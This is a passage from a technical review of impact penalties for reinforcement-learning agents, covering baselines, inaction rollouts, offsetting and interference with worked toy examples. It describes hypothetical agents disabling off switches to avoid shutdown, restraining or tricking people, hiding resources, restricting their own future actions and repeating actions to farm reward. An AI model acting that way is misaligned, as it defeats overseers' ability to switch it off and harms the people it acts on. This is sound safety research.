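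In another test by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent can disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before the agent reaches the goal. With the initial inaction baseline, agents penalized using relative reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch when the penalty used truncated differences, but not when it used absolute differences. With the starting-state baseline, every penalized agent left the switch alone, probably because disabling it is irreversible. Turner and colleagues' agent, however, did disable the switch with a starting-state baseline. The two groups implemented their penalties differently, and it is still unclear whether this baseline prevents agents from disabling the switch.

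### People who react to the agent

Turner had encountered interference earlier, under the name "clinginess", while designing a penalty for every kind of change not on an approved list. Such a penalty applies to changes other people cause and to the small knock-on effects of the agent's own actions, so the agent has a reason to take precautions everywhere to prevent change.

Comparing the world with one in which the agent did nothing removes the simplest form of clinginess, but not the form that arises when people respond to the agent's actions. In one of Turner's examples, the agent pushes a vase to the left, and a person then decides to break it, which is possible only because the vase moved. If the agent had never acted, the vase would be whole, so the initial inaction baseline penalizes the agent for the person's decision. This gives the agent a reason to stop people from responding to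 its actions. The stepwise baseline doesn't penalize the agent for that decision, because by the time the person breaks the vase, it has already moved in both of the worlds being compared.

If the agent isn't penalised for what people do in response to it, it can avoid the penalty by getting people to do the damage. But if the penalty covers people's reactions, it encourages the agent to restrain them. Turner suspected that this trade-off might be fundamental. He could not find a way to distinguish manipulation from ordinary influence without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable. One reply to him was that the danger of the agent restraining people may be smaller than it looks, because keeping people from acting would itself be a very large effect, which a penalty that covers effects on people would discourage.

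### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

The stepwise baseline also has trouble with delayed effects, which appear some steps after the action that caused them. For example, an agent might drop a vase from a high balcony, and the vase would hit the ground two steps later.

| Step | Actual state | Initial inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | vase falling | vase in hand | vase in hand |
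| 2 | vase falling | vase in hand | vase falling |
| 3 | vase broken | vase in hand | vase broken |

If the deviation measure counts broken vases, the agent is penalized from step 3 onwards under the initial inaction baseline but never under the stepwise baseline. The stepwise baseline gives no penalty because the vase is intact in both the actual and baseline states at step 1, and by step 3 it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step.

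The usual fix is an inaction rollout, a forecast of what happens from a state if the agent does nothing from then on. After each action, the penalty compares a rollout from the actual state with one from the stepwise baseline. At step 1, the agent lets go of the vase, so the actual rollout starts with the vase falling and the baseline rollout starts with it still in the agent's hand. After one step of doing nothing, the vase is whole in both rollouts. After two, it is broken in the actual rollout only, and this difference remains for the rest of the forecast, so the agent is penalized. At step 2, both rollouts start with the vase falling, so they are identical and the agent is not penalized again.

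To turn the two rollouts into one number, Krakovna and colleagues replace each value V(s) in the deviation measure with a "rollout value", a weighted average over the whole forecast:

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ V(Fᵏ(s))

Here *k* counts the steps of the forecast from 0, and the factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. If V is the number of whole vases and γ = 0.9, the vase in hand has a rollout value of 1. The falling vase counts as whole for only two steps, so its rollout value is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. The penalty for letting go is the difference, 0.81.

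Relative reachability and attainable utility need rollouts less than a count of broken vases does, because they register a loss as soon as the agent can no longer prevent it. Without rollouts, they miss damage that the agent could still prevent but won't. Turner and colleagues show this with an off switch that shuts the agent down unless the agent disables it within two steps. Their auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step the agent stays on. With γ = 0.996, the value in their experiments, disabling the switch at once has a value of 250. Doing nothing for one step has a value of 249, because the calculation assumes the best behaviour afterwards, which is to disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling it at once is therefore only 1. A rollout has the agent do nothing at both steps, which ends in shutdown with a value of 0, so the penalty becomes about 250. In the experiments,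 the agent without rollouts disabled the switch unless λ was above 1, while the agent with rollouts and a stepwise baseline accepted the shutdown.

Rollouts can still miss slow effects. Turner and colleagues compare the two forecasts at a single future step, the ninth in their experiments, so an effect that takes longer adds nothing to the penalty. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) lists the choice of a long enough window among the baseline's open problems. The formula above has no cut-off, but it discounts later effects, so with γ = 0.9 a vase that took fifty steps to fall would add only 0.005 to the penalty. The designer also has to decide what the forecast assumes people will do. If it includes their responses to the agent's action, the penalty covers those responses after all.

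### An agent frozen in mid-air

An inaction rollout forecasts what would happen if the agent took one action and then did nothing, which makes some harmless actions look disastrous. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a jump. The agent can't control its landing in the forecast, so the penalty for jumping includes a fall that won't happen. A machine in continuous operation is nearly always partway through something, such as carrying a pallet or holding a valve open, so many of its actions would look bad if it stopped there.

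Turner had noticed the same flaw in his work on clinginess. If someone pushes a vase off a table and catches it, as they knew they could, they haven't caused a side effect, but a forecast that assumes they do nothing after the push includes a broken vase. He corrected this by penalizing a predicted effect only if it also happens when the agent carries out its whole plan. Lindner and colleagues suggest forecasting with a policy other than inaction, such as the agent's current one. Both ideas need a better model of the world than an inaction rollout does, because they require predictions for every action the agent might take, not just for doing nothing.

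Forecasting what would happen if the agent froze also has an advantage. People may want to switch the agent off at any moment, so a plan that is harmless only if nobody interrupts it is dangerous. Juggling bombs is an example, even for a skilled juggler. A penalty based on the frozen forecast includes this risk, but one based on a forecast in which the agent always finishes what it started does not. A designer who expects to interrupt the agent might therefore accept some excessive penalties for jumps.

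### When the agent runs for years

The initial inaction baseline becomes harder to use the longer an agent runs. Armstrong and Levinstein observed that the difference between a world with the AI and one without it compounds with time. If an agent has run a widget factory for ten years, its effects are compared with a world where the factory stood idle for a decade, its customers bought from someone else and its workers took other jobs. Nobody can observe that world, so the agent has to predict it, and the prediction becomes less accurate every year.

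The penalty grows too, because it counts old effects again at every step. If the machine splashed one patch of paint for every widget, the total penalty for a thousand widgets would be 1,000 under the stepwise baseline and 500,500 under the initial inaction baseline. Relative reachability can't grow like this, but once the two worlds differ greatly it is already near its maximum, and new damage adds little. The agent also always has a reason to push the real world back towards the imagined one. Naiff and Goel warn that reversing changes from long ago could do severe harm, because people have since made decisions that depend on them.

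Elapsed time also causes a more technical problem, because it makes the penalty depend on the time as well as the state, which breaks the Markov assumption behind standard reinforcement learning. An empty biscuit plate and a clean floor have a deviation of 6 at step 4, when the man should still have six biscuits left, but a deviation of 0 at step 10, when he would have finished them anyway. The starting-state and stepwise baselines don't have this problem, since the first never changes and the second depends only on the previous state. The designer could add a clock to the state, but then an agent that never restarts would never be in the same state twice, which makes learning harder. Krakovna has suggested drawing a single baseline state at random from the inaction rollout that begins at the start, or penalizing the agent once, at the start, for the difference between the forecast outcomes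 of its policy and of inaction.

It may not be clear when the start was. In a simulation it is the beginning of the episode, but a factory controller that runs for years has no episodes, so the designer has to pick a date. Naiff and Goel discuss a compromise in which the agent chooses a policy for the next τ steps and compares it with doing nothing over the same period. Within that window, this works like the initial inaction baseline, including the incentive for the agent to undo its own effects. It misses effects that appear after the window, as the stepwise baseline does without rollouts. But the comparison world has at most τ steps to diverge from the real one.

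### What counts as doing nothing?

Both inaction baselines rely on "doing nothing" being well defined and safe. In a grid world, the no-op is one of the listed actions, but Krakovna acknowledged on AXRP that inaction is not so well defined in the real world. For a robot arm holding a heavy part, doing nothing could mean holding its position, cutting power to its motors, or putting the part down before stopping. The agent's effects would be compared with a very different world in each case.

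Comparing the agent's effects with those of doing nothing can be dangerous, even when "doing nothing" is clearly defined. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car along a winding road. Doing nothing at any point would lead to a crash, which would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling the coffee itself. It also isn't penalized for any other damage the crash would have caused. If the penalty uses an absolute difference instead of a truncated one, the agent is penalized for steering, because a car that stays on the road differs greatly from a wrecked one.

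The stepwise baseline is especially vulnerable to this problem because it compares the agent's action at every step with the driver letting go of the wheel. The initial inaction baseline is safe if the car was parked when the episode began, but Lindner and colleagues point out that it also fails if the agent took over from a human driver while the car was moving. They consider designing safe baselines for continuous control an open problem that researchers must solve before using impact penalties for such tasks.

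A designer can replace inaction with some other default behaviour. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defines attainable utility preservation by comparing each action with one designated baseline action, which doesn't have to be a no-op. For the car, the default could be to follow the road, as Krakovna and colleagues suggest, though they note that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. An expert could write a safe policy for each machine, but this takes time and isn't always feasible. Turner has proposed training a deliberately simple policy as the default, so that the penalty measures how far the agent departs from ordinary, unambitious behaviour. With any of these defaults, the penalty doesn't cover harm that the default would also have caused, so the designer has to know that the default is safe before relying on the penalty.

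## When should an agent undo its own effects?

An agent penalized with the initial inaction baseline can lower its penalty by bringing the world closer to the state it would be in if the agent had never acted. Researchers call this offsetting when the agent does it by undoing the effects of its own earlier actions. Offsetting may undo the result the agent has just achieved, or it may repair damage the agent caused along the way.

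### The vase on the belt

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues tested for offsetting with a variation on their sushi belt. The belt carries a vase, which breaks if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The designers want the agent to take the vase off and then stay put.

In a simplified version, the vase breaks at step 3 if left alone, and the agent lifts it off the belt at step 1. Breaking the vase would then take three steps, one to put it back and two for the belt to carry it over the edge. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reachability of the broken vase is 0.99³, or about 0.97. The vase is broken in the comparison world from step 3 onwards, so from then on the reversibility penalty is 1 − 0.97 = 0.03 at every step while the agent's vase is safe (ignoring the agent's own position). If the agent puts the vase back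 at step 2, the vase breaks at step 4 and the penalty falls to zero.

Relative reachability gives the same result. An agent with an intact vase can reach many states that an agent with a broken vase cannot, but the truncated difference ignores those gains. The only state that has become harder to reach is the one with the broken vase, so the agent receives a small penalty for saving the vase.

The experiments matched this reasoning. With the initial inaction baseline, the discounted versions of the reversibility penalty and relative reachability scored 0 because the agent took the vase off and then put it back. Undiscounted versions with truncated differences avoided this offsetting, because the agent can still break an intact vase later, so saving it removes no options. Every version with absolute differences produced offsetting, because absolute differences also penalize the options gained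 by keeping the vase intact. All the penalties did well with the starting-state baseline, where the vase is intact, and with the stepwise baseline.

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline partly to prevent agents from undoing effects they were rewarded for. They imagined a robot that rescues things people have thrown away by mistake. It might rescue a vase, collect the reward and then dispose of the vase anyway. Under the stepwise baseline, a rescued vase stays safe if the agent does nothing next, so keeping it adds no penalty.

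A one-time reward causes another problem that the stepwise baseline doesn't solve. If the agent can put the vase back within reach, it can lift the vase at every other step and earn 500 instead of 50, as it did in the first version of Krakovna's test. Relative reachability never exceeds 1, so the penalties for lifting and returning the vase total at most 2λ per cycle. The agent therefore gains from repeating the cycle whenever λ is below 25, whichever baseline the penalty uses.

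### The open door

By 2020, Krakovna had concluded that some offsetting is desirable. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent must open the door to go from a house to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent can prevent this by shutting the door behind it.

With a stepwise baseline, inaction rollouts and a deviation measure that counts only whether the vase ends up whole, the penalties are:

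| Action | Forecast after the action | Forecast after doing nothing instead | Truncated penalty | Absolute penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door | vase breaks | vase stays whole | 1 | 1 |
| Walk on, leaving the door open | vase breaks | vase breaks | 0 | 0 |
| Shut the door | vase stays whole | vase breaks | 0 | 1 |

The agent receives the full penalty for a broken vase as soon as it opens the door, and shutting the door doesn't cancel it. With truncated differences, the total penalty is 1 whether or not the vase survives, so the agent has no reason to spend time shutting the door. With absolute differences, shutting the door doubles the total. The initial inaction baseline compares both outcomes with a world in which the agent is still at home behind a closed door. Only a broken vase then adds to the penalty, so the agent shuts the door.

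*Test cases for impact regularisation methods*, a list of puzzles by Daniel Filan, includes a larger version of this case. An AI system has built most of a nuclear power plant that will soon start running, but it has not yet added the safety features. If the system stops now, the plant will leak radiation. The stepwise baseline therefore treats the leak as the default, and the system has no reason to prevent it. The penalty depends on the order of the work, since a system that built the safety features first would never face this choice.

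A defender of the stepwise baseline could reply that the safety features should come first, in case somebody switches the system off halfway. That is good advice for a power plant, but the agent can't follow it with the door, because it has to open the door before it can close it.

### The red light

In Krakovna's *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), a second example has an agent driving along a straight road from A to B, with a reward for reaching B. A car that has accelerated keeps its speed by default. The states are:

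- s₀: the car is standing at A.
- s₁: the car is moving towards a red light, and a pedestrian is crossing.
- s₂: the car has run the light and hit the pedestrian.
- s₃: the car reaches B after running the light.
- s₄: the car has stopped at the light.
- s₅: the car has accelerated again after stopping.

Accelerating takes the car from s₀ to s₁. The forecast from s₁ includes the collision and the forecast from s₀ does not, so the agent is penalized for the collision before anyone is hurt. In s₁, doing nothing leads to s₂ and matches the stepwise baseline exactly, so the agent receives no further penalty for hitting the pedestrian. Braking to reach s₄ would save the pedestrian, but it would delay the reward and, with absolute differences, probably bring a penalty as well, so the agent keeps driving and hits the pedestrian.

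In the earlier case of the car on a winding road, the danger came from treating a driver who lets go of the wheel as the default. Here the agent starts in a safe, stationary car and creates the danger itself. The initial inaction baseline is still the world in which the car never moved, so hitting the pedestrian counts as a deviation and the agent has a reason to brake.

Stuart Armstrong replied that the example shows why a penalty needs some understanding of what things mean, because killing a pedestrian is bad and making a pigeon fly off the road is fine. Krakovna disagreed about what the example shows. She wants the baseline to encourage the agent to undo *any* delayed effect it has set in motion, and the deviation measure to weigh the pedestrian more heavily than the pigeon. She argued that relative reachability and attainable utility would do this weighing because hitting the pedestrian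 removes more options. She also doubted that impact measures could work entirely without some understanding of what things mean.

Another commenter suggested comparing each possible next state with the present one, since a death is a bigger change than a stop. Turner liked the idea but thought it would give the agent a strong reason to avoid being switched off. The agent is running now and could stay running, so allowing a shutdown would count as an enormous change.

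### Letting the reward protect the result

In these examples, whether the agent should undo an effect depends on whether the effect is part of the task. People want the vase taken off the belt so that it survives, and putting it back defeats that purpose. The agent opens the door only to get to the shop, and nobody needs it to stay open. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for offsetting in both cases. Krakovna describes this as a trade-off, because the feature that stops the agent from putting the vase back also stops it from correcting delayed effects.

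She proposes returning to the initial inaction baseline, which encourages both kinds of undoing, and preventing the bad kind with a state-based reward that rewards the agent at every step while the task remains done. She considers this division of labour reasonable because nobody can expect a designer to list everything the agent should not do, but specifying the task's intended results is part of saying what the agent *should* do.

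On the simplified belt, with the reversibility penalty summed over 20 steps and no discounting of the rewards, the arithmetic is:

| Plan | Total deviation | Return if lifting the vase pays 50 once | Return if each step with the vase off the belt pays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the vase on the belt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lift it and keep it off | 0.56 | 50 − 0.56λ | 20 − 0.56λ |
| Lift it, then put it back | 0.03 | 50 − 0.03λ | 1 − 0.03λ |

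If the agent receives the reward only once, putting the vase back is better for every λ above zero. Raising the reward from 50 to 5,000 would change nothing, because the agent keeps it either way. If the agent is instead rewarded for every step the vase is off the belt, putting it back reduces the penalty by 0.53λ but loses 19 in reward, so the agent keeps the vase off the belt for any λ below about 35. A longer episode would barely change this threshold, because each extra step would add 1 to the reward and about 0.03λ to the penalty. Lifting the vase repeatedly also stops being worthwhile, because the agent earns no reward while the vase is on the belt.

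The same arrangement works for the door. A reward for being at the shop doesn't depend on whether the door is open, so the agent loses only a little time by shutting it and avoids the penalty for the broken vase.

### Results that nobody can list

The vase example has only one result worth protecting, but a cure for cancer would have many. On AXRP, Filan asked about such a cure, which people would want because patients would take it, live longer and do things with the extra years. Writing all those consequences into a reward seems very hard. If the reward covers only the existence of a working cure, the agent could keep the cure and lower its penalty by making sure nobody could use it. Each patient the cure saves adds to the deviation from the comparison world, where that patient died.

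Filan's list of test cases includes a smaller example in which a system paints a car pink. The owner notices and posts about it online, which changes many computers and many people's states of mind in ways that are hard to reverse. The system can prevent this by tricking the owner into not noticing the new colour. A reward for every step the car stays pink would not discourage the trick. An undiscounted penalty, which prevented offsetting in the belt example, would not discourage it either, because the trick prevents an effect that the system could not easily reverse later.

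Krakovna agreed that the good consequences of a task are hard to specify and to separate from its side effects. Pollution from a power plant and longer lives from a cure both result from completing a task, but the agent should clean up only the pollution. She thought telling such effects apart might require information about human preferences. When asked for a general solution, she said "I don't really have a good answer" and called for more research.

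This difficulty also affects cumulative tasks, such as making widgets. Suppose a machine earns 1 point for each widget it makes, and the deviation measure adds 1 for every widget that would not exist if the machine had done nothing. With λ = 0.1, the machine loses 0.1 points per step for each widget that exists, which cancels the widget's reward after ten steps. The machine therefore earns more by scrapping each widget as soon as it is rewarded. The stepwise baseline would penalize the machine only once per widget, giving it no reason to scrap any.

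Krakovna's remedy would reward the machine at every step for each widget that still exists. This stops the scrapping but also gives the machine a reason to keep its widgets away from customers, who might wear them out. Rewarding it for every widget a customer has ever received would avoid that problem but would not protect whatever the customer does with the widget.

Lindner and colleagues objected to her proposal partly because some tasks have no goal state. The designer can reward the agent for keeping a task done only if there is some state in which it is done, and the widget machine keeps earning points without ever reaching one. Lindner and colleagues concluded in 2021 that offsetting was "still an unsolved problem" and that researchers needed a new baseline that would prevent bad offsetting but still allow the good kind.

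### Restarting the baseline when reward arrives

Krakovna also suggested an option for designers who can't write a reward that protects the result, which is to reset the initial inaction baseline each time the agent receives a task reward. The new baseline is what would happen if the agent did nothing after that reward. She corrected a summary of the post that described the baseline as the last rewarded state itself, because that would be a kind of starting-state baseline and would bring back interference.

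In the belt example, the agent collects its reward of 50 for lifting the vase, and the comparison world restarts with the vase off the belt. From then on, putting the vase back would add to the penalty, but leaving it off would not. In the shop example, the agent earns nothing until it arrives, so the door is still closed in the comparison world and the agent has a reason to close the door it opened.

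The method requires sparse rewards, which arrive rarely and only for finishing something. Designers often add small "shaping" rewards for progress to speed up learning. If the agent received one for getting through the front door, the comparison would restart with the door open, and the agent would have no reason to close it.

If the widget machine finishes a widget at every step, the comparison restarts at every step, and the baseline is the stepwise baseline, the state that would follow from doing nothing in place of the last action. If the machine then opens a valve that will flood the yard ten steps later, it is penalized for the forecast flood at once and has no further reason to close the valve. If it finishes only one widget every hundred steps, then until the next widget is done, it has a reason to close the valve. For the same reason, the designer can't combine restarting with a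 reward for keeping the task done, because that reward also arrives at every step.

Even when rewards are rare, restarting needs inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode. Without them, an agent that reached the shop before the wind rose would collect its reward, and the vase's later fall would become part of the new default. The rollouts prevent this by penalizing the agent for effects it has already set in motion.

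Restarting also partly helps with the cure. Once the agent has received its reward, patients take the cure in both worlds, so the agent gains nothing by stopping them. However, the forecast made at the moment of reward penalizes the agent for every life the cure will save, just as it penalizes a power plant's builder for future pollution. The agent could lower that penalty by making the cure harder to use before handing it over. Krakovna mentioned restarting in her answer to Filan but said it felt "a bit hacky".

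### Taking elapsed time out of the baseline

Returning to the initial inaction baseline also loses the Markov property, because that baseline, unlike the stepwise one, depends on elapsed time. Krakovna suggests two ways to remove this dependence, but both have drawbacks.

Drawing a single baseline state at random from the inaction rollout requires only a model of what happens when the agent does nothing, but it no longer compares states at the same moment, which is what prevented interference. In the sushi belt example, if the baseline is an early state, the diner has not yet eaten the sushi, so the agent has a reason to save it. A late baseline avoids this, but it may penalize the agent at the start because later changes have not happened yet.

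Suppose an agent is penalized once, at the start, for the forecast effects of its whole policy. If it plans to open the door and shut it again, it receives almost no penalty, because the vase survives just as it would if the agent did nothing. A commenter objected that a penalty on the entire policy does not fit easily into standard reinforcement learning. Krakovna replied that the designer could choose a random number of steps, simulate the agent's policy and the policy of doing nothing for that long, and compare the resulting states. She acknowledged that this requires a complete model of the environment.

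For a cumulative task, the single penalty also has the weakness of any one-time charge, because the reward from lasting damage can outgrow it.

### An agent that ties its own hands

Armstrong raised a different objection to the stepwise baseline in July 2020, a few days after Krakovna's post. He showed that the baseline can make an agent dynamically inconsistent, meaning the agent has a reason to restrict what its future self can do.

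In one example, a robot earns a reward for standing on a blue button eight steps away. It also has an auxiliary reward, which it never tries to earn, for standing on a red button. The red button is seven steps away at the start. The first four steps of the direct route to the blue button bring the robot nearer to the red one, and the last four take it further away. An attainable utility penalty with absolute differences applies to each of these changes.

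Suppose the blue button gives a reward of 2, the red button gives a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and λ is 1. Reaching the blue button is worth 2 × 0.9⁸ = 0.86. On the way, the value of the red button rises from 0.9⁷ to 0.9³ and falls back, so the penalties add up to 2 × (0.73 − 0.48) = 0.50. That leaves the robot with 0.36.

Now suppose the robot can first block itself from moving south for the next 40 turns, without using a turn to do so. It needs three southward moves to reach the red button, so the button's value drops from 0.48 to about 0.01, and the robot receives a single penalty of 0.47. After that, no step changes how soon it could reach the red button, so it walks to the blue one without further penalty and ends up with 0.39. It gives up nothing it would have used, since it was never going to the red button. The longer an agent runs, the more it can gain this way, because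 one penalty for disabling itself can replace any number of later ones.

In *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020), Armstrong shows that the inconsistency comes from the deviation measure, not from the way the stepwise baseline restarts at every step. Attainable utility measures how well the agent could do if it acted as well as possible, so its value depends on which actions are available, and the agent can change that value by removing some of them. A measure that depends only on the state of the world, such as a count of broken vases, is an ordinary reward function, so it doesn't give the agent this reason to remove actions under any of the three baselines.

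Defining the restriction as part of the state doesn't remove the problem. A designer could leave the list of actions unchanged and add a state in which moving south has no effect. The agent would formally count as consistent, but it would still have a reason to enter that state. A commenter proposed having a separate system calculate the penalty as though the agent were unrestricted. This works only if the agent cannot convince that system that it really has given up the actions.

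Switching to the initial inaction baseline changes how the robot restricts itself, but it still has an incentive to do so. In the comparison world, the robot stays where it started, seven steps from the red button, so it receives a penalty whenever it could get there sooner. It would therefore make sure that reaching the button always took at least seven turns, if it could do so easily.

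## Can a side effect be defined as a loss on future tasks?

Each penalty described so far starts from a formula, and the main argument for it is that it gives sensible results in examples. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues started instead by asking why people mind side effects. They answered that people will want to use the same environment again, for tasks they haven't thought of yet. If a robot breaks a vase while crossing a room, nobody can later ask it to put flowers in that vase. Krakovna added on AXRP that the broken vase wouldn't matter in a "throwaway environment" that nobody would ever use again.

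On this view, a side effect is a loss in the agent's ability to carry out possible future tasks. The current task can have any reward function. The widget machine's splashed paint is a side effect if it makes later uses of the factory harder, whether or not the machine ever finishes making widgets. The designer has to describe the possible future tasks, which Krakovna and colleagues consider simpler than describing every possible side effect.

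### Rewarding the agent for what it could still do

Krakovna and colleagues consider only two tasks, the current one and one unknown future task. The environment is not reset between them, so the future task starts from the final state of the current one.

Each state *i* of the environment is a possible goal, and F(i) is the probability that the future task will be to reach it. Krakovna and colleagues assume no knowledge of the future, so they make every state equally likely to be the goal, with F(i) = 1/|S|. The future task gives a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and 0 otherwise. They expect these simple tasks to cover more complicated ones, since an agent that leaves two vases whole can also do a task that needs both.

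The goal distance Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps that the best policy for reaching goal *i* takes from state *s*. The value of that future task is the discounted distance:

Vᵢ(s) = E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

This is the same quantity as the reachability of state *i* from *s*.

The remaining question is when the future task begins. Krakovna and colleagues treat the discount factor γ as the probability that the current task continues for another step. In a non-final state, the current task therefore stops with probability 1 − γ, and in a final state it has certainly stopped. This gives the auxiliary reward, which the agent receives at every step on top of its task reward:

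r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ(s)

D(s) is 1 if s is a final state and 1 − γ otherwise. The weight β sets how much the future task matters compared with the current one. β has the same role as λ in the earlier penalties, except that the designer adds the future-task term instead of subtracting it.

Because of the factor 1 − γ, the agent can't get more reward by delaying the end of the task. Suppose the average value of the future tasks in some state is *v*. An agent that stays there forever collects (1 − γ)βv at every step, for a discounted total of βv. It would receive the same amount at once by ending the task in a state of equal value.

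In the toy vase room with γ = 0.9, the average value over the six possible goals is 0.87 both at the start and after the detour, but it falls to 0.47 after the straight path, which breaks the vase. The rewards along the straight path add up to about 0.9 + 0.51β, and those along the detour add up to about 0.81 + 0.87β. The robot therefore goes around the vase if β is above about 0.25.

Rewarding the agent for being able to return to its starting state is a special case of this method in which that state is the only possible future goal. With the uniform distribution, the starting state is one of many possible goals, so an agent that has to break eggs still has other future tasks to protect.

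### Holding on to the plate

The reward described so far does not depend on who caused a loss. If a diner eats the sushi on a conveyor belt, no future task involving that sushi can be completed, so the agent has a reason to take the sushi away first. Krakovna and colleagues use this problem to define interference formally.

They start from a baseline policy π′, which represents what the agent does by default, such as nothing. Interference is any departure from the baseline policy for a purpose other than the current task. To isolate such purposes, they take the original decision process and set the task reward to zero everywhere. In this no-reward process the agent earns only the auxiliary reward, and the value of a policy π from the starting state is:

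W_π(s₀) = E[Σ γᵀ r_aux(s_T)]

The sum runs over all time steps *T*. The auxiliary reward creates an interference incentive if some policy π has W_π(s₀) > W_π′(s₀). To avoid this incentive, no policy should earn an agent without a task more total auxiliary reward than the baseline policy π′ does.

Their smallest example has two states, which we can picture as food on a plate (x₀) and food eaten (x₁). The agent starts in x₀. Action *a* lets the diner eat, which leads to x₁ for good. Action *b* holds on to the plate, so the state stays x₀. The baseline policy always takes *a*. The future tasks have these values:

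| Current state | Task 0: reach x₀ | Task 1: reach x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| x₀, food on the plate | 1 | γ |
| x₁, food eaten | 0 | 1 |

Both policies earn the same reward in the starting state. From the next step on, the baseline policy is in x₁ and earns (1 − γ)βF(1) at every step, which comes to γβF(1) in total. An agent that always holds on to the plate stays in x₀ and earns γβ(F(0) + γF(1)) in total. It does better than the baseline policy if F(0) + γF(1) > F(1), which simplifies to:

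F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1)

With γ = 0.99, the agent takes the food unless the future task is more than 100 times as likely to need an empty plate as a full one. If both are equally likely, it always takes the food. Taking the food keeps the full-plate task possible and delays the empty-plate task by only one step, because the agent can let the diner eat later.

The same incentive would be worse in a capable agent. In a note added to the AXRP transcript, Krakovna warned that such an agent might try to gain control of its environment, to keep it stable and stop people from eliminating options.

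### A reference agent that has to get there too

Krakovna and colleagues remove the incentive by comparing the agent with an imaginary reference agent. If the real agent is in state *s* after *T* steps, the reference agent is placed in a state *s′*, reached by running the baseline policy from the start for the same number of steps. If the baseline policy is to do nothing, this is the initial inaction baseline. They chose it so that an agent would have a reason to shut a door it had opened.

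The method then draws a future goal, and both agents head for it by the best route. Whichever arrives first waits for the other, and the future task pays only once both are there. If the real agent needs *n* steps and the reference agent needs *n′*, the reward arrives after the larger of the two. In a deterministic world, where each action has only one possible result, the value of the task is therefore:

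Vᵢ(s, s′) = γ^max(n, n′) = min(γⁿ, γⁿ′) = min(Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(s′))

The maximum turns into a minimum because γ is below 1, so a longer wait means a smaller reward. If either agent can never reach the goal, the value is 0.

In the plate example, the reference agent is in x₁ from the first step on and can't reach x₀, so an agent that holds on to the plate earns nothing for task 0. It earns only min(γ, 1) = γ for task 1, while the baseline policy earns 1, so taking the food now loses reward.

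The proof that this works in every deterministic world is short. Take any policy π, and let s_T and s′_T be the states that π and the baseline policy reach at step *T*. For every goal *i*, the smaller of two values is no larger than the second one:

min(Vᵢ(s_T), Vᵢ(s′_T)) ≤ Vᵢ(s′_T)

An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so it earns exactly the right-hand side. Multiplying both sides by (1 − γ)βF(i)γᵀ and summing over all goals and steps gives W_π(s₀) ≤ W_π′(s₀). No policy does better than the baseline policy, so there is no interference incentive.

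The proof does not carry over to worlds with random events. It also applies the factor 1 − γ at every step, which assumes that no state is final. If an agent could end its episode before the diner ate, it would immediately receive the whole reward for future tasks, with the sushi still counted as available. The baseline policy would go on to lose those tasks, so ending early could bring more reward. This gap affects tasks with a goal state. The proof does cover a widget machine that never finishes, as long as its factory is deterministic.

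### What the definition leaves open

Filan pointed out on AXRP that this definition of interference concerns only the best policy when there is no task. It doesn't rank the other policies, and an agent with a task will follow one of those. An auxiliary reward of zero everywhere would cause no interference under this definition, since the baseline policy would tie with every other policy, but it would not protect the vase.

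Interference can return when the agent has a task. Suppose a kitchen has two eggs, a person eats one and leaves the other by default, and a state records only the number of eggs left. Without a task, the agent can't improve on doing nothing. But if its task is to make an omelette with one egg, the person will eat the other, and the agent will be unable to do any future task that needs an egg. Those tasks count because the reference agent would still have an egg. The agent can keep the full auxiliary reward by using one egg and hiding the other from the person. The reward therefore gives the agent a reason to leave the person hungry, even though it satisfies the definition.

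Krakovna agreed that the ranking of other policies matters and said she had no satisfying answer. In the sushi example, one would want to compare the different paths to the goal, including those that push the dish off the belt, but this comparison quickly comes to depend on the details of the task. She called the definition the most precise she had found so far, but "not the final answer".

Comparing the two agents goal by goal can detect losses that a measure of the agent's total options would miss. One such measure is empowerment, which is how much control an agent's actions give it over future states. Krakovna and colleagues considered penalizing a drop in empowerment below the baseline, but this penalty would miss an exchange of one option for another. If an agent took the sushi off the belt and put a vase in its place, it would lose the vase and keep the sushi, and its empowerment could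 stay the same. The comparison with the reference agent gives no credit for saving the sushi, so the broken vase still counts as a loss.

### How close is this to relative reachability?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in his *Alignment Newsletter* that he found it encouraging that a more principled starting point gave results similar to those of earlier methods. Krakovna also found this reassuring. She said on AXRP that the aim was to give existing ideas a better theoretical grounding, and that relative reachability had been "a bit ad hoc".

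Shah worked out the comparison in detail. For any two numbers, min(a, b) = b − max(b − a, 0). With every state equally likely as a goal, averaging over the goals in a deterministic world gives:

average of min(Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(s′)) = average of Vᵢ(s′) − d(s; s′)

Here *d* is relative reachability, as Krakovna and colleagues defined it in 2018. The first term on the right depends only on the baseline state. With a starting-state or initial inaction baseline, the agent cannot change that term, so rewarding the left-hand side has the same effect as penalizing *d*. In the toy room, the straight path gives 0.87 − 0.45 = 0.42.

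With a stepwise inaction baseline, the first term does depend on the agent, because each baseline state follows from the agent's previous state. An agent could then get more reward by keeping more options available in its baseline states, for example by taking the sushi off the belt. Combining the future task reward with the stepwise baseline therefore reintroduces interference, whereas combining relative reachability with it does not.

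The other difference Shah identifies is in the weights. Relative reachability applies its full weight at every step until the episode ends, while the future task reward multiplies its weight by 1 − γ until then. Suppose γ = 0.99 and an agent's damage keeps the deviation at *d* for the rest of the episode. Under relative reachability, the total penalty is λd if the agent stops at once and about 10.5λd if it stops ten steps later. A robot that had to break eggs for an omelette therefore has a reason to rush the rest of the job. Under the future task reward, the total penalty is βd no matter when the robot stops.

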